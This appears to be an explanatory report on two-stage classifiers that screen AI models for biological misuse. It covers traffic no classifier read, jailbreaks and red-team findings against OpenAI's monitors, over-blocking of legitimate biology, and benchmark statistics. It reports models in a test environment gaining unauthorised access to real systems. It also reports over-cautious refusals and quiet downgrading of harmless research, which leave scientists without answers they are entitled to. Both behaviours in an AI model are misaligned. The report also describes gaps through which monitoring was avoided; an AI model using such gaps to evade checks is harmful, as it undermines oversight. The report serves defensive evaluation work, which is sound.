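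A pipeline may depend heavily on one part even when all its parts are running. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all layers of defence. According to OpenAI's account of the test, the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which made that monitoring a potential single point of failure. OpenAI also describes this monitoring as more robust than checking only the final answer, because the monitor can consider the model's intent.

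FAR.AI also judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way. It later reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that GPT-5's safeguards against CBRN risks were stronger than those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. These results are compatible with the concern about a single point of failure, since a system that resists attacks well while its monitor runs can still resist them poorly when the monitor is off.

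### Traffic that no classifier reads

In the largest published gap of this kind, Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on 133 million contractor exchanges. The company had overlooked its human feedback platforms entirely, and The Next Web reports that its February 2026 risk report hadn't treated them as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

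The lack of flags could have revealed the problem much earlier. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's later cascade, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,000 flags. Contractor traffic may differ from ordinary traffic, but zero flags in eleven months is hard to explain except by a broken or missing check.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent on these platforms during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate attack exercises, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

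This result is reassuring but incomplete, because the review was also a cascade. Staff saw almost nothing that Sonnet 5 hadn't flagged, so they could hardly have found what it missed. Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely. thezvi agrees, and suspects that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had avoided being screened by them rather than fooled them.

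A second gap on the same platforms came from stolen access. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and that, for about two weeks, they could access models including Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

Companies also switch safeguards off for testing and rely on isolation to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes models that ran without cyber safeguards in an outside evaluation environment. A misconfiguration gave the models internet access, and they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A biological evaluation could go wrong in the same way if its classifier were switched off and its isolation failed.

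Developers sometimes deliberately run a specialist classifier on only part of their traffic to test how well it works. Anthropic, for example, deployed a classifier for nuclear weapons as an experiment on a percentage of Claude traffic. In tests on synthetic exchanges, it caught almost 95% of the harmful ones. If a classifier like that covered a random fifth of traffic, it would catch only about 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% of all harmful exchanges, because it would not check the other four fifths.

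To find uncovered traffic, a company can list every route to its models, including those used by contractors, internal tools and business customers, and regularly test each one with a harmless message that should trigger a flag. Exemptions should expire automatically, and logging should stay on when blocking is switched off. These measures mostly take engineering time, though they will also cause some interruptions when an exemption expires before the work is finished.

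### Harmless research blocked as dangerous

If the system treats a topic match as a sign of danger, it blocks harmless research. LatchBio's test suggests that the reasons given for a block can also be poor. Qwen3Guard flagged a malaria gene drive as sexual content and a study of how flu strains are related as a jailbreak. A researcher who received either explanation would not know how to reword the request.

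The testers who attacked ChatGPT agent also reported 25 cases in which it seemed needlessly cautious in safe biological conversations. Some over-blocking is deliberate. Anthropic gives its classifiers a "safety margin" that includes harmless and low-risk dual-use requests, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

False alarms affect some users much more than others, which an average rate doesn't show. At a rate of 1%, someone who asks one biology question a week loses an answer about every two years. A researcher who asks 40 a day has a 33% chance of losing at least one answer on any given day. If the researcher's questions are about pathogens and the rate on those is 10%, the system wrongly blocks an average of four a day. People who work on vaccines, diagnostics and disease control are affected most, and they may turn to a less careful provider.

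Hidden restrictions can also mislead users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic changed course in June 2026 after criticism that it had quietly downgraded certain requests made to its most capable model. A scientist who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote an answer may rely on it too much or wrongly conclude that the better model is poor at biology. A visible notice prevents this, but it also lets an attacker know that a request triggered the classifier.

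Bans are the most serious consequence. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the people in Anthropic's five biological cases were working scientists. Anthropic banned their accounts but acknowledged it couldn't assert that they intended harm. The users had also got around regional restrictions and tried to obscure the purpose of their research, so these aren't clear examples of over-blocking. Still, a scientist with an unusual but legitimate project could find it hard to prove good intentions after a ban.

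The simplest protection is for a topic match to only send the exchange to the specialist, without blocking the answer or counting against the account. A student who asks 500 biology questions in a term triggers about 500 escalations under topic routing, which show only that the student studies biology. For the false alarms that remain, users need a visible explanation and a way to appeal to someone who knows the field. Vetted access helps only those who qualify for it. All of this takes staff time, which the company pays for, whereas researchers bear the consequences of most uncorrected false alarms.

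### Failures, signs and remedies

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| First stage doesn't escalate | The specialist finds harm in a sample of unescalated traffic | Lower the threshold; escalate unreadable outputs; use account signals |
| Neither stage owns the category | Border cases pass with no verdict from either stage | Give each category an owner and name a default owner |
| Specialist receives incomplete text | The specialist's input is shorter than the exchange; recall drops in some languages | Send the question with the answer; split long text; translate; screen sequences separately |
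| Threshold no longer fits after an update | Escalations or flags jump or fall on the day of the update | Reset both thresholds for each version and check live rates |
| Both stages make the same error | The specialist rarely clears false alarms about named diseases | Use different kinds of evidence and expert labels |
| Harm builds up over many exchanges | One account has many moderately high scores | Add up scores over time and have experts review the account |
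| Verdict comes too late | Users see text, or agents act, before a block | Hold back risky text and check actions before they run |
| Classifier times out | There are fewer verdicts than exchanges sent for checking | Escalate first-stage failures; retry the specialist, then block or use a weaker model |
| A product or group of users isn't covered | A busy service produces no flags | Send test messages through every route; make exemptions expire; keep logging on |
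| Harmless research is blocked | Blocks and appeals cluster among biologists | Use topic only for routing; explain blocks; offer appeals and vetted access |

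## Testing the joined pipeline

Because OpenAI tested its two tiers on different sets in 2025, multiplying their recalls doesn't give the pipeline's recall. A test of the whole pipeline needs one set of labelled exchanges that goes through both stages in order. It also helps to run the specialist on the exchanges that the first stage didn't escalate, as in this invented example with 200 harmful exchanges:

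| | Specialist flags | Specialist clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage escalates | 158 | 22 | 180 |
| First stage doesn't escalate | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The first stage has a recall of 90% and the specialist, tested alone, has 85%. Together they catch 158 of the 200 harmful exchanges, or 79%, with a margin of error of about six points. Of the 20 exchanges the first stage misses, a lower escalation threshold could recover the 12 that the specialist would flag, but not the 8 that it would clear. The test exchanges should enter through the real product, as user messages do, because truncated inputs, timeouts and forgotten exemptions don't show up when engineers run the classifiers by hand.

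Comparing two pipelines is harder than comparing two classifiers, because a pipeline has two thresholds and many pairs of them give the same false positive rate. The fair comparison is between the best pairs:

R*(f) = max R(t1, t2), subject to F(t1, t2) ≤ f

Here t1 and t2 are the thresholds for escalating and blocking, R and F are the pipeline's recall and false positive rate, and f is the highest false positive rate the company will accept. The pipelines should also have the same limit on how much they escalate, or one may score higher just because it escalates more. Testers should choose the thresholds on one half of the data and measure recall on the other half. The harmless half of the test should be about biology, since almost any specialist looks precise on harmless text about unrelated subjects.

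### Misses in traffic that never escalated

A labelled test set contains only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to include. To look for others, a company can have experts read a random sample of the traffic that the first stage let through. Suppose they read 3,000 exchanges and find nothing harmful. If a share p of that traffic is harmful, the chance of such a clean sample is:

(1 − p)^3000

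If reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 unescalated exchanges and find none harmful, they can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of the unescalated traffic is harmful. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of that size would contain no harmful exchanges only about 5% of the time. (The rule of three, a common shortcut, gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the sample size.) In ten million unescalated exchanges, 0.1% is 10,000 misses. Lowering the limit to 100 misses would take 300,000 readings, again with no harmful exchanges found. All these figures assume that the reviewers recognise every harmful exchange they read.

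In the earlier example, 30 exchanges in a million were harmful and the first stage missed 4% of them, or 12 in every ten million exchanges. A sample of 3,000 exchanges has about a 0.4% chance of including a miss. If the first stage missed half of all harmful exchanges, the chance would still be under 5%. A sample with no misses is therefore very weak evidence that the first stage works well.

Random sampling works better for more common harms. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took de-identified conversations with its predecessor, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns might break its harassment policy. At that rate, 3,000 turns would include one or two such cases. The method, which OpenAI describes as experimental and sometimes significantly biased, measures the chat model without its safeguards.

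**Planted items.** A company can send exchanges it already knows to be harmful through the ordinary route and count how many escalate. This measures the share of harmful exchanges missed, which is far more informative than misses as a share of all traffic. If the first stage escalates all 300 planted items, then with 95% confidence it misses no more than 1% of similar exchanges. In ten million exchanges with 300 harmful ones, that means at most three misses instead of 10,000. However, planted items can't test for kinds of requests their writers didn't think of. They also have to be kept out of the training data, which BioGuard's test questions were not.

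*RefusalBench* offers a good pattern for writing test prompts. It has 47 bundles of three prompts, plus 15 control prompts that every model should refuse. Within each bundle, the task and its framing stay the same and only the biological risk changes, from benign to borderline to dual-use. A topic router should escalate all three prompts. A suspicion router should score them in order of risk, and if it gives all three the same score, it is probably responding to the framing.

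**Weighted sampling.** Reviewers can instead concentrate on exchanges that scored just below the escalation threshold. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.30 and reviewers again read 3,000 of ten million exchanges:

| First-stage score | Exchanges | Read | Harmful | Estimated misses | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 200 | About 460 |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 900,000 | 700 | 0 | 0 | About 3,900 |
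| Below 0.05 | 9,000,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 | About 90,000 |

Each estimate is the share found harmful in a band multiplied by the band's size. A plain random sample would almost certainly have found none of these 200 misses, so the weighted sample is much better for deciding whether to lower the threshold. The weighted sample is much worse for the lowest band, where the limit is now 90,000. A dangerous request in plain technical language is likely to be in that band.

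The pipeline can also send the specialist a random sample of, say, 1% of unescalated traffic. In the running example, that adds about 98,000 exchanges in ten million to the 192,000 that the specialist already reads. The sample would contain a harmful exchange only about once in every 80 million exchanges, but under topic routing it can show whether the first stage is missing more biology. The first stage fails to escalate about 8,000 biology exchanges in ten million, nearly all of them harmless, and about 80 of those will be in the sample. If that number rises to 400 after an update, the first stage is missing a fifth of all biology exchanges. A company can therefore use harmless biology as a substitute for harmful biology when monitoring a topic router. A suspicion router has no such common substitute, which makes it harder to audit.

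### What attackers found in OpenAI's systems

Expert attackers can produce the harmful exchanges that random samples almost never contain. Sixteen biosafety experts attacked ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, trying to get as much dangerous content as they could, as measured by scoring sheets based on the company's threat model. Of their 179 submissions, they considered 110 unsafe and 69 safe but worth reviewing. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds.

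Sixteen out of 179 is 9%, but this isn't a failure rate, because testers chose what to submit and OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations they tried. The testers also used early versions of the monitoring system, so the result doesn't measure the released version.

The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. It had access to the monitor's reasoning and the policy text, which ordinary attackers don't see. The first rounds used an older model, o3, with earlier safeguards, but all seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched them. OpenAI gives only the total, which doesn't show how many attacks remained. Counts of four, two, one and none over the four rounds would suggest that few were left, while one, two, two and two would suggest many more.

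OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is more informative about what the monitor adds to the model. Nineteen testers with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours attacking the model through the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for a bioweapon, and that the monitor would have blocked all three. On an attack platform run by the security company Gray Swan, 28,367 attempts produced 277 good jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted these into six types and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were harmless answers that the scoring sheet had wrongly counted as harmful.

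With no misses in 58 examples, the true miss rate could still be about 5%, even if OpenAI chose the examples at random. The

phrase "would have been blocked" also leaves open whether the monitor was blocking answers during the attacks. If it wasn't, attackers had little reason to disguise answers from it. The UK AI Security Institute, which knew how the monitor worked, found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI was patching it at publication and says that an attacker developing it in practice would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned. In 80 hours, FAR.AI found a possible way past the monitoring, but the method produced much worse answers.

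In tests of GPT-5.5, persistent attacks by experts got the model itself to fail, but the safeguards around it blocked the severe jailbreaks that OpenAI had verified. This is evidence that the safeguards can catch what the model lets through. However, OpenAI does not report the number of attacks, testers or hours, and blocking known attacks shows only that the system can handle those attacks.

Testers of a biology pipeline need the exact configuration that the company will release, and enough time to attack it again after the fixes. In cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards. The institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

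For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards together, tried systematic variations of them, and ran automated searches for new ones. The replay found no material regressions. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for the tested model alone. Figures like this help readers judge how much weight to give a claim that nobody broke a system.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by the filter

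A test of the whole system counts a success if either the chat model refuses or the filter blocks the answer. The combined result is what matters for safety at the time of the test, but it makes the filter hard to assess, especially when the model refuses well. In OpenAI's tests without the monitor, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones. A thousand severe prompts would therefore give the monitor only about two unsafe answers to catch, and the system could score almost perfectly with the monitor off.

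Testing the monitor properly requires harmful answers. One source is a version of the chat model trained to be helpful without refusing, which OpenAI already makes when it measures dangerous capabilities. Testers should record the model's answer and the filter's verdict separately for every prompt. If the filter blocks only what the model would have refused anyway, it adds little protection while increasing costs and false alarms.

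Outsiders usually can't do this. LatchBio tested open classifiers by themselves partly because its benchmark couldn't separate the effect of the AI companies' classifiers from that of their other system-level safeguards.

### What BioTIER measures

SecureBio's benchmark partly separates the two kinds of refusal. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sent each of the 542 prompts to each model ten times, with no earlier conversation and no tools. If the API reported a refusal or a content filter, they counted a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the answer contained the specific information the prompt asked for. An answer with warnings counted as an answer, while general remarks in place of the requested details counted as a refusal. The graders reached consensus on about 96% of the answers.

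Across 52 models, refusal rates on the 398 dangerous and dual-use prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One theme, which the researchers don't name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Tests of a pipeline should therefore report results by theme, although each theme has few prompts. A first stage that escalates all 12 prompts in one theme could still miss up to 22% of similar requests.

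The scores also go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026, within weeks of their first tests:

| Model | First test | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

None of Gemini's refusals in the first test came from the API, but almost all of its refusals in July did. If the model itself hadn't changed, Google's new filter blocked nearly everything the model used to refuse, plus another 28% of the prompts. Unlike the first score, the July score doesn't show what Gemini would do without the filter.

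BioTIER scores only the final outcome, but a company with access to its own pipeline could use the same prompts to test the hand-over. It would record whether each prompt escalated and what the specialist then decided. The right results depend on the routing rule:

| Prompts | Topic routing | Suspicion routing | Specialist's verdict for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 249 highest-risk | Escalate | Escalate | Block |
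| 149 dual-use | Escalate | Escalate | Block, but allow for verified researchers |
| 60 harmless, close to the boundary | Escalate | Either | Allow |
| 84 harmless, other biology | Escalate | Mostly don't escalate | Allow |

If the system answers a highest-risk prompt, the record shows whether the first stage did not pass it on or the specialist cleared it. Some of the dangerous themes are about equipment, regulations or places more than organisms, so they would be a hard test for a topic router. The 60 prompts close to the boundary, where over-refusal was concentrated, test whether the specialist can clear the prompts that an oversensitive first stage sends it.

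The benchmark can't show how often a topic router escalates unrelated requests, such as recipes and essays, because every prompt concerns biology or biosecurity. It also has no jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, though SecureBio plans to test jailbreaks and other languages. A refusal rate doesn't measure how much an answer would help an attacker, because a wrong answer to a dangerous question counts the same as an accurate one.

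### When the experts disagree

All these scores depend on labels, and experts disagree about dual-use biology. Suppose two equally qualified biologists independently mark cases "block" or "allow" and disagree on a share d of them. On each disputed case, any classifier agrees with exactly one of the two. Its average agreement with them therefore can't exceed:

1 − d/2

If two biologists disagree on 20% of cases, a classifier's average score against their labels can be at most 90%. For example, a classifier that scores 97% against one biologist's labels can score at most 83% against the other's. A difference of two or three points between pipelines may therefore reflect whose labels the testers used.

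Discussion among experts produces cleaner labels but doesn't remove the problem. Marshall and colleagues included a prompt only if the reviewers reached consensus, and they acknowledge that the risk thresholds are still subjective. Real traffic hasn't gone through that selection, so it probably contains more disputed cases than the benchmark. BioTIER's graders reached 96% consensus on whether an answer contained the substance of what was requested, not on whether the request was dangerous.

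Labeling errors can also look like changes in a model. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5, the share of safe answers on hate speech fell from 94.3% to 86.8%. An investigation found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policy allows.

Testers can reduce this problem by having at least two experts label each case before they discuss it, publishing how often the experts agreed, and reporting results on the disputed cases separately. The disputed cases are still useful for testing the first stage, because two biologists who disagree about whether a virology answer should be released will usually agree that it should go to the specialist.
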